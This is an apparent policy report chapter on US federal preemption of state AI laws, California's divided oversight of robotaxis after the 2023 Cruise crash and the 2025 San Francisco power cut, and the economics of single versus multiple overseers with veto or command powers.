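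*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) concerned two women who developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug. They argued that state law required the manufacturers to give a stronger warning. Federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name version, so the manufacturers could not change it themselves. They could have asked the Food and Drug Administration for help, but the court held, again 5–4, that federal law still blocked the claims, because the test was whether a company could do what state law required "independently", without waiting for permission. Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court had let a similar claim proceed against a brand-name manufacturer, which was free to strengthen its own label.

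The Supreme Court also held in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) that a company doesn't lose a preemption argument merely because it could have stopped selling the product, since a company could avoid almost any conflict between laws that way. Leaving a country is a poor answer to a direct conflict for much the same reason.

Most state AI rules resemble the avocado rule more than the drug label, because a developer can usually write another report or run another test without asking a federal agency. That might change if Congress required federal approval for each model update. If a state then ordered a developer to correct a fault within a week, and the federal agency took a month to approve the correction, the developer could rely on *PLIVA*.

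Until a court rules, a company has to assume the state law is valid. It can ask a judge to block the law in advance, as the avocado growers did. Or it can ignore the law and argue preemption when sued, as the drug companies did, but it faces the penalties if it loses. A company that can obey both federal and state law would be safer doing so while it contests the state law.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

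Congress could settle much of this with an express preemption clause, and in 2025 Republicans added one to a tax and spending bill. The clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models or systems. Hung (2026) points out that it would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law, and put no federal oversight in their place. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

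Trump then used his own powers, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). He complained of "50 discordant" state standards and called for a single "minimally burdensome" one. Only Congress can create that standard, so Trump told White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal. The proposal was not to override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data centre matters or a state's own use of AI. In the meantime, he directed federal departments to put pressure on the states.

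Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department can sue a state without a new statute, but it needs a legal ground. Trump suggested that some state laws conflict with existing federal regulations and that others interfere with commerce between states. The second argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even those raised in other states. The task force can't suspend a law itself, so a state can keep enforcing the law until a judge blocks it.

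Trump told the Commerce Department to find the most "onerous" state AI laws and withhold from those states the federal broadband money left after they have paid to build networks. He told other departments to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws during the grant period. A poor rural state might well give up an AI law for broadband money, but if it refused, its law would remain valid. Departments also need some basis in a grant's statute to add a new condition. Trump acknowledged this limit by ordering the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

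Trump asked the head of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A valid federal regulation could do that, but Congress created the commission to regulate communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and it isn't clear that its powers cover how an AI developer reports on a model.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework of proposals for Congress, including one to override state laws that did not fit a national standard. The framework is a request for legislation and does not change anyone's legal duties. Technology companies and investors praised it, while legislators in states with strict AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

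The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Trump wanted the commission to explain, by 11 March, when this law overrides state rules that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". On 1 July the commission voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a draft statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

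Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, had argued in February that a policy statement could not have this effect. The FTC's statute doesn't expressly override state law, and states have always had their own consumer protection laws. The only remaining ground would be a conflict between state and federal law, and Jung thinks courts are unlikely to find that a general ban on deception creates one. The commission could try to write a binding rule, but it would have to show that the deceptive practice is widespread and follow a procedure that could take years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, made the argument more bluntly in its July comments to the FTC. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

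### Pressure without a legal ruling

The administration has had some success without going to court. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to publish safety and child-protection plans, with penalties capped at $1 million. A committee approved it unanimously. In February the White House told Utah's legislators in a letter that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but the legislature had political reasons to listen to a president from its own party.

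The order doesn't seem to have discouraged other states much. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of advanced models hire independent auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the technology industry had asked for a veto. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

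### The Colorado case

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law Trump criticised by name in the order. It required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Trump claimed the requirement might force AI models to produce false results so that protected groups received equal treatment.

That claim is weaker than it sounds, because changing a tool's output needn't involve deception. Suppose a recruitment tool has learned from a company's past decisions to give low scores to applicants over 50. Its developer retrains it and tells employers how it now calculates the scores. Colorado might have required that change, but the developer has still obeyed the FTC's law because it hasn't misled anyone. A state law that made the developer hide the change would conflict with the FTC's law. Jung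 knew of no state law in effect in February that required a model to produce deceptive output.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, but Colorado rewrote it before it took effect and before any court ruled on the argument. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on telling people when AI is involved in a decision. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

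The suits may have made the legislature act sooner, but Colorado already had its own doubts about the law. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, and legislators postponed it in 2025. The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, and companies operating there got lighter duties. But the legal question was not resolved, so the administration has no precedent to use in California or New York.

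The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had shown no sign of suing any state over an AI law or withholding money. This is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's suit over Colorado's law, unless the White House no longer counted that case because Colorado had replaced the law.

### A federal ceiling and a federal floor

Congress can override state rules by setting either a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling prevents states from going beyond the federal requirements, while a floor requires every company to meet those requirements but lets states add stricter ones.

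The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most powerful models. According to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Section 9 is a ceiling on three subjects:

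- transparency about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon
- outside audits and verification
- reporting of safety incidents

States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. They could still apply general laws, protect children, decide how their own agencies use AI, and regulate the organisations and people who use it. Trahan's office names existing measures in California, New York and Illinois as the targets, although the word "new" might suggest that older state laws would survive.

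On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill's protections a minimum for state laws instead of a maximum. The bill would then displace weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people better. Trahan had not published the revised text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have an independent audit every year, by an auditor with no financial interest in the developer. Suppose a state required the same audit every six months. A developer could satisfy both rules by having two audits a year, so they would not directly conflict. If Congress passed the yearly requirement without a preemption clause, the state's rule would probably survive, as California's avocado rule did. The table gives the likely result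 for this rule and some variations.

| State rule | Under the July ceiling | Under the proposed floor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer needs an audit every six months | Barred | Stands |
| Developer needs an audit every two years | Barred | Gives way to the yearly audit |
| Audit every six months, but the auditor may own shares in the developer | Barred | Unclear: more frequent but less independent |
| Hospitals must audit the AI tools they use | Allowed | Probably allowed |

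The third row is a problem for any floor, because somebody has to decide which rule protects people better. A developer might have to guess until a court answered. Publication raises a similar problem, because the bill lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from a published audit. If a state required the full report, a developer could obey both laws by removing nothing, though full publication could help hackers. A court might still find, as in the airbag case, that the state had frustrated a choice that Congress gave developers.

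A ceiling is easier to apply, but it blocks even state rules that cause no conflict. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that the bill would override state law immediately, while the market of federally licensed verifiers would take years to build. The bill's timetable supports this concern, because large developers would have at least a year before their first compliance audit. Delaying the ceiling until federal audits begin would remove most of this objection.

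### Who could enforce the federal rules?

The FRONTIER Act would take some rule-making away from the states but let them help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. The state would normally have to warn the federal Attorney General, who could join the case. If the federal government had already sued over the same violation, the state could not start its own case. If the federal government sued later, the court would pause the state's case and resume it only if the federal one ended without a decision on the merits. A developer would therefore usually face only one active lawsuit over each violation, even though several authorities could sue.

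The bill would also create a federal stop order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. According to Trahan's office, no other federal body could restrict a model on those grounds. Its summary describes no similar limit on the states. A state might therefore still ask a court to stop a dangerous model under an ordinary law, such as public nuisance law, and the developer could then have to comply with orders from two governments.

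### The case for one national standard

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade association CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could make some withdraw from certain states (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers also mentions laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect or keep. These requirements could directly conflict if a site has no permitted way to check ages, but a site can comply if it is allowed to look at an identity document and delete it immediately.

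CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the cost of complying with state laws.

The small-business argument also fits the FRONTIER Act poorly, because the bill's audit duty would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The argument works better against broad state laws that cover ordinary employers and software firms, but the bill would leave many of those laws in place.

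A stronger argument is that a developer can't sensibly train a different frontier model for each state. If California made developers change how they train a model, people in Texas would get the changed model too, though they didn't vote for anyone who made the rule. Trump raised this concern about state laws reaching beyond their borders. It applies much less to rules that require reports or audits, which don't change the model.

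### The case for state authority

Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce the Utah bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and argues that they acted because Congress did not. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. On 22 November, the National Governors Association asked Congress for a similar division, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general has also opposed federal preemption.

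Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve any direct contradictions. This would work when a state law conflicts with a federal one, but not if New York required something that Illinois prohibited and Congress had no rule on the subject.

Some supporters of federal regulation oppose the ceiling too. Charlie Bullock called the June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The July version was narrower. Critics still disagree about how long its ceiling would last. ARI complained that it had no end date, while Keith reports that Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption clause. ARI and Fiefia may have been discussing different drafts.

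The governors' division seems the most sensible starting point, because a state knows more about its own schools and hospitals than about testing a frontier model. It is a reason for Congress to address catastrophic risk properly, but a much weaker reason to stop states from regulating that risk before Congress has done so.

### Votes and rulings up to December 2026

As far as is publicly known, no court had displaced a state AI law on the basis of Trump's order or the FTC's theory by early December. Congress had not passed a general override. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and no later vote is known. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

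Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the floor. A floor could pass the House on Democratic votes alone, but in the Senate most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The floor would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concluded in June that overriding state laws would require a bipartisan deal. For now, a developer has to obey each state's valid AI laws as well as any federal ones.

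## Where has divided authority over an AI system failed?

State and federal authorities both regulate robotaxis (self-driving taxis), and California splits its share of the work between two agencies. The record in California is unusually detailed because the agencies published their orders and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, released a long account of what it told each agency after a serious crash in 2023.

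### Who could stop a robotaxi

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, investigates defects. San Francisco's police, firefighters and transport agency have to deal with the cars on the street.

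| Authority | What a company needed from it in 2023 | What the authority could stop |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | A permit to test or deploy driverless cars | All driverless operation in California |
| CPUC | A permit to carry passengers | Passenger service in California |
| NHTSA | No permit, but the company had to report crashes | Defective cars anywhere in the country, through a recall |
| City emergency and transport services | No permit | Very little, though police could impound a car running on a suspended permit |

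The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets out the different tests that the two state agencies apply. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. The CPUC checks that the company has insurance and a DMV permit, then reviews its passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and how they reach a person if something goes wrong. A company could protect its passengers well even if its cars sometimes block fire engines.

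On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise and its rival Waymo expand their services in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and been in a collision with a fire engine.

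At that time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It didn't want to go that far, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. In September the city asked the CPUC to reconsider the expansion, but the commission had not acted by 24 October.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

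At about 9:30 p.m., a Nissan driver hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the car's software then misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

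Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what its staff had told the authorities, and filed the firm's report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). By 6:45 on the morning after the incident, Cruise managers and staff had discussed the dragging in two meetings, and more than 100 people had attended at least one of them. Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole incident. It planned to play the video at that day's briefings and wait for questions.

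| Time on 3 October | Authority | What it saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection |
| 10:30 | NHTSA | A video that kept freezing; Cruise sent the full file at 13:40 |
| 11:30 | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed: the full video with glitches, or a video that ended at the car's first stop |
| About 12:30 | CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video |
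| 15:30 | City transport, police and fire services | The full video, played up to six times without a fault |

During the NHTSA briefing, the Cruise employee showing the video paused it at the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone then said that the last thing you would want to do was move with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise's staff disagree about who said this, but none of them pointed out that the car had moved with the pedestrian under it.

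The afternoon meeting went differently because the video worked. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and another asked whether it had moved with the woman under it. Cruise's staff answered yes. Two of them were seeing the full video for the first time, and one later described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

### Three weeks to a suspension

Cruise also filed a written crash report with NHTSA on 3 October. The paralegal who wrote it didn't know about the dragging, and the report left it out. On 5 October the CPUC asked for information and video, and gave Cruise 14 days to reply. The next day *Forbes* reported a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman.

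On 10 October the DMV asked for the full nine-camera video, while Cruise told NHTSA in a follow-up report that there was nothing new. On 13 October Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute edit from six cameras, without the angles that showed the dragging most clearly. Officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day. NHTSA had already had the same file for ten days. It opened a formal investigation on 16 October.

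The California Public Utilities Commission received the video on 19 October, the day of its deadline. In its written answers, Cruise said that the car had pulled out of its lane but not that a person was underneath.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote that it had learned of the second movement only through a discussion with another government agency, which it did not name. NHTSA and three city services had known since 3 October, so any of them could have been the source. KQED reported that the CPUC quickly suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers.

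### Cruise's account and the law firm's findings

Most of the Cruise employees who met the DMV said that they had played the full video, or tried to. One agreed with the DMV that the full video had not been played. An examination of the presenter's computer did not establish which account was right. When the DMV saw the six-camera edit on 13 October, an official reportedly complained that it was not the nine-camera video the DMV had seen before. The complaint gives Cruise's account some support, but the official could also have been referring to a nine-camera video that froze or stopped early.

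Quinn Emanuel concluded that the weight of the evidence indicated Cruise had shown the DMV the full video, but that Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words either way. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Different teams had gone to different briefings, and nobody senior made sure they all gave the same facts.

The firm did not find evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It argued that a company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV was unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA on the same day. This is reasonable, but the report also records second-hand accounts of a Cruise employee saying "we dodged a bullet" when the DMV didn't notice.

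The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The finding on intent has also looked weaker since November 2024, when Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

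### What each authority imposed

| Authority | Measure against Cruise |
|---|---|
| DMV | Suspended both driverless permits, which Cruise never regained |
| CPUC | Suspended the passenger permit and, in June 2024, imposed a $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | Investigated, and in September 2024 obtained a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports |
| Justice Department | A $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 |

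Cruise also recalled 950 driving systems in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision. It paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

The CPUC's penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, the maximum allowed (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. The commission also objected to a blog post of 24 October, in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The most detailed public account of the affair is still the one Cruise paid for, because the CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation.

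These penalties were tiny for a company backed by GM. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise could no longer run its main business in its home city. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But so many cars asked for help at once that the remote staff fell behind.

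The Assembly's paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some must have stopped more than once. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive.

Workers had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. The city had little leverage because it doesn't license Waymo.

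The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut, but Waymo still needed the CPUC to accept an updated passenger safety plan. San Diego's public transport agency protested, partly because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys as they had blocked streets in San Francisco.

CPUC staff dismissed the protest, replying that safe driving on public roads was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a policy question for a separate proceeding. They approved the plan on 14 August 2026. Staff had considered the power cut in May, when they asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and Waymo's answer also covered public safety. But neither approval addressed the San Diego agency's objection about trolley tracks, because one came before the evidence and the other mostly concerned passengers.

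### What California changed

In 2024 the state legislature passed AB 1777, a law on how driverless cars deal with police and emergency crews. The DMV adopted detailed rules under it on 28 April 2026 and gave itself milder powers to reduce a company's fleet, restrict where or when its cars run, or require a person in the car. In August 2023 it needed Cruise's agreement to take that kind of measure.

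From 1 July 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California DMV (2026) warned manufacturers that they could lose their permits if they fail to do so.

The notice carries no fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what happens after the notice is more important. Worse, the police don't have to send the DMV a copy. If a car runs a red light in front of an officer, the DMV may depend on the car's owner to report it. The DMV relied on Cruise in much the same way in 2023. A simple remedy would be to require the police to send the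 DMV a second copy.

The rules also give local officials limited power over where the cars go. During an emergency, officials can send a company an electronic message marking an area on the map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

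The phone rule would have helped on 20 December. The two-minute order might have kept other cars away from the substation, but it can't do much about a car already stopped and waiting for remote help. Companies must also report such stoppages to the DMV, which used to learn about them from social media and the news.

### Tesla's robotaxis with drivers

These rules apply only to cars that legally count as autonomous. Tesla sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi", but a person sits in the driver's seat and supervises the software. Tesla holds the same kind of permit as a limousine company and had not applied to either state agency for a driverless permit, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

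The dispute is mostly about Tesla's choice of name and what it has to disclose. In March 2026, a senior official at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) said that Tesla was not running an autonomous vehicle service and that the reporting rules for such services did not apply to it. Waymo has to give the commission data about each trip and every time a car gets stuck for more than two minutes. Electrek (2026) calls Tesla's exemption a "regulatory blind spot".

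That is fair about what the public knows, since customers could easily assume that both services meet the same rules. But a driver who can take the wheel removes much of the risk of a stranded car, and Tesla was still using drivers in August.

### Five points of failure

In each of these cases, somebody could have noticed the trouble before it became serious. The signs in the table are inferences from a few incidents in one state, and nobody has tested how well they predict failures elsewhere.

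| Point of failure | Early sign | Evidence from California |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities have unequal information | The company briefs each authority separately, or one asks for a file that another already has | NHTSA got Cruise's video on 3 October, the DMV on 13 October and the CPUC on 19 October |
| Authorities grant permits on different tests | An agency answers a safety complaint by naming another agency | The CPUC's reply about San Diego's trolleys |
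| The people affected lack power | The same warning keeps coming from a body that can't give orders | San Francisco's objections before and after August 2023 |
| Stop orders have limited reach | An authority has to ask for voluntary action, or the service continues elsewhere | The DMV's deal to halve Cruise's fleet; its later order covered only California |
| Each authority relies on another | An approval rests on an earlier one that predates new evidence | Waymo's expansion before and after the power cut |

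The evidence is strongest for unequal information, because the dates are clear and the DMV acted 11 days after it got the video. It's weaker for the lack of local power. San Francisco's warnings about blocked emergency crews were right, but the slower expansion it wanted from the CPUC might not have prevented the October crash. Waymo's argument that local vetoes would produce a patchwork of rules also has some merit, because a car can cross several cities in an hour.

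The DMV's order left Cruise free to test with safety drivers in California and to run driverless cars in other states. This limited reach did less harm than it might have because Cruise chose within days to pause its driverless service everywhere. A company less worried about its reputation might have kept running driverless cars in Texas.

Relying on another agency's decision can also speed up a suspension. Under the CPUC's rules, a DMV suspension automatically suspends the company's permit to carry passengers, so the company can't keep selling rides while the CPUC repeats the investigation. The rules for reinstatement are less clear, because one CPUC decision requires the commission to decide for itself that the service is safe, while a later one only bars the CPUC from reinstating a permit before the DMV does.

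The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, would let staff restore the authority once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Transocean's rule for its Deepwater Horizon rig also left people unsure when command had transferred, but that confusion arose at the start of an emergency.

### Would a single authority have done better?

Imagining the same events with only one regulator helps separate the effects of divided authority from a company's own faults. The robotaxi would still have dragged the woman, because a software error caused it to. Waymo would still have had too few remote workers on the night of the power cut. Cruise's staff could have kept quiet about the dragging with one regulator as easily as with several.

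Divided authority didn't cause the DMV's lack of milder powers in August 2023 either. The DMV's own rules allowed it only to suspend a permit or take no formal action, and a single regulator with those rules would have had the same two options. Much of the delay in the Grok inquiries also came from each regulator's own procedure.

Divided authority delayed the sharing of Cruise's video. A single regulator would have had the file on the afternoon of 3 October, and Cruise would have found it harder to send different people with different knowledge to each briefing. At Überlingen, a controller in another centre saw the danger but could not reach the controller in charge. Divided authority also explains why the CPUC could approve Waymo's expansion without deciding whether stalled cars would block San Diego's trolleys.

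But the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. If it had been the only regulator and had missed the end of the video, it might have found out much later, or only from the *Forbes* article. The clearest questions on 3 October came from city officials, who had no power over Cruise's permits. GM, which oversaw Cruise but had no regulatory authority, later pressed it to include the dragging in its third report to NHTSA.

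Divided authority worked better in an earlier case, after a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit for driverless testing, before anyone knew what was wrong. NHTSA then traced the crash to a tiny rounding error, which had caused the software to wrongly register a loss of position and shut down. The agency's investigation led to a recall of the three affected vehicles.

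## Is one overseer safer than several?

California's divided system delayed news of the Cruise crash, but the DMV eventually learned of it from another agency. Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly with simple models of committees and government agencies. Their answers depend a lot on whether each overseer can give orders or only refuse.

### Orders and refusals

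An authority that gives orders can require an action, such as keeping every chatbot log for 180 days. An authority with only a veto can block an action by withholding consent but can't require one.

Two authorities with vetoes can't put an operator in a direct conflict, because the operator can always satisfy both by not acting. In the notation used earlier, A ∩ B contains at least the action of doing nothing. When two authorities give orders instead, the operator can't satisfy both by doing nothing. The crew over Überlingen could not both climb and descend, and staying level would have disobeyed both instructions.

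Giving several authorities a veto can cause deadlock. In Bosnia, the UN and NATO could each block an air attack, so the risk was that Serb forces would advance with no air attack to stop them.

Doing nothing keeps an unreleased model in the laboratory but leaves a chatbot in public use running. If either authority can issue a stop order alone, the system runs only as long as neither vetoes it.

Stop orders from different authorities don't conflict with one another, but they can conflict with an order to continue, as Telekom Deutschland found when it tried to stop serving Bank Melli.

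### Two keys for a nuclear missile

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton nuclear warhead. American law barred the United States from giving Britain the warheads, so they stayed in American custody. If the Americans had stored them all at one base, readying the missiles could have taken up to 57 hours.

The British and American governments divided the controls instead. An RAF key started the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead. This cut the launch time to 15 minutes, and neither country could use the weapon without the other.

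A double veto suits an action that is worse to do wrongly than to do late, such as launching a nuclear missile. A mistaken launch could not have been undone. Delay was also dangerous, because the missiles stood above ground and an attack could have destroyed them before launch, but losing a missile was better than starting a nuclear war by mistake.

The arrangement came under strain in the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when 59 of the missiles were ready to fire within 15 minutes. American strategic forces, who held one key, were on a higher alert than the RAF, which held the other. Neither government tried to launch a missile against the other's wishes, so nobody knows how reliably the second key would have prevented a launch.

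Crews of the American Minuteman missile also need two people to launch. Both check the order against a sealed code, then turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach. Because they work for the same government, the rule protects against a rogue or mistaken officer but not against a bad decision by that government's leaders. An AI developer that requires two of its own managers to approve a release gets the same limited protection. It would need an outside authority's consent for something like the Thor arrangement.

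Giving each of two authorities a veto is reasonable when a developer wants to publish a powerful model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. It is a bad idea for an urgent security fix, because attackers can use the flaw while the second authority considers the request.

### What another check does to mistakes

Suppose two overseers each wrongly approve 10% of harmful actions and wrongly block 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, a harmful action passes only when both are wrong, so 1% of harmful actions pass (0.1 × 0.1). A good action passes only when both are right, so 81% of good actions pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 19% are blocked. If one approval is enough, 19% of harmful actions pass and 1% of good ones are blocked.

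| Rule | Harmful actions that pass | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two can approve | 19% | 1% |
| Both must approve, but one copies the other in half of cases | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All of five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), gives the general formulas. If two overseers each independently approve a proposal with probability p, it passes with probability p² when both must approve and p(2 − p) when approval from either is enough.

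To choose between these rules, Sah and Stiglitz look at the cases in which the overseers disagree. Both should have to approve if it is better, on average, to hold back in those cases. Let α be the share of proposals that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one and x₂ the loss from a harmful one. An overseer approves a good proposal with probability p₁ and a harmful one with probability p₂. Requiring both approvals is better if:

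αx₁p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂)

For example, a company proposes 1,000 changes to a medical chatbot, of which 950 are good and 50 harmful. With the 10% error rates, one overseer lets through 855 good changes and 5 harmful ones. A second veto blocks about 86 more good changes and 4 or 5 more harmful ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful change does more than 19 times as much harm as a good change does good. For a third veto, the ratio would have to exceed 171, because so few harmful changes are left to catch.

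A ratio of 19 is easy to believe for a chatbot that gives advice on drug doses, but much harder for one that suggests recipes.

The table also shows that a second veto adds less protection when the overseers aren't independent. If one overseer copies the other in half of cases, the second veto adds only half as much protection, and the two together still block more good actions than a single overseer would. Copying needn't be deliberate. Two regulators that rely on the company's own test report will both miss whatever the company left out.

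Letting any two of three overseers decide reduces both kinds of error. But a vote works only if each authority has agreed that the others can outvote it, as the EU's privacy regulators have. Malaysia and Canada have no such agreement about Grok. Voting also causes delay and takes hours of work, which *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) mentions as well-known drawbacks of committees.

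The 10% error rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. A regulator that approves a harmful product may hear about it from the victims, but if it blocks a good product, nobody finds out what the product would have done. Regulators may therefore overestimate their accuracy and underestimate the harm their vetoes do.

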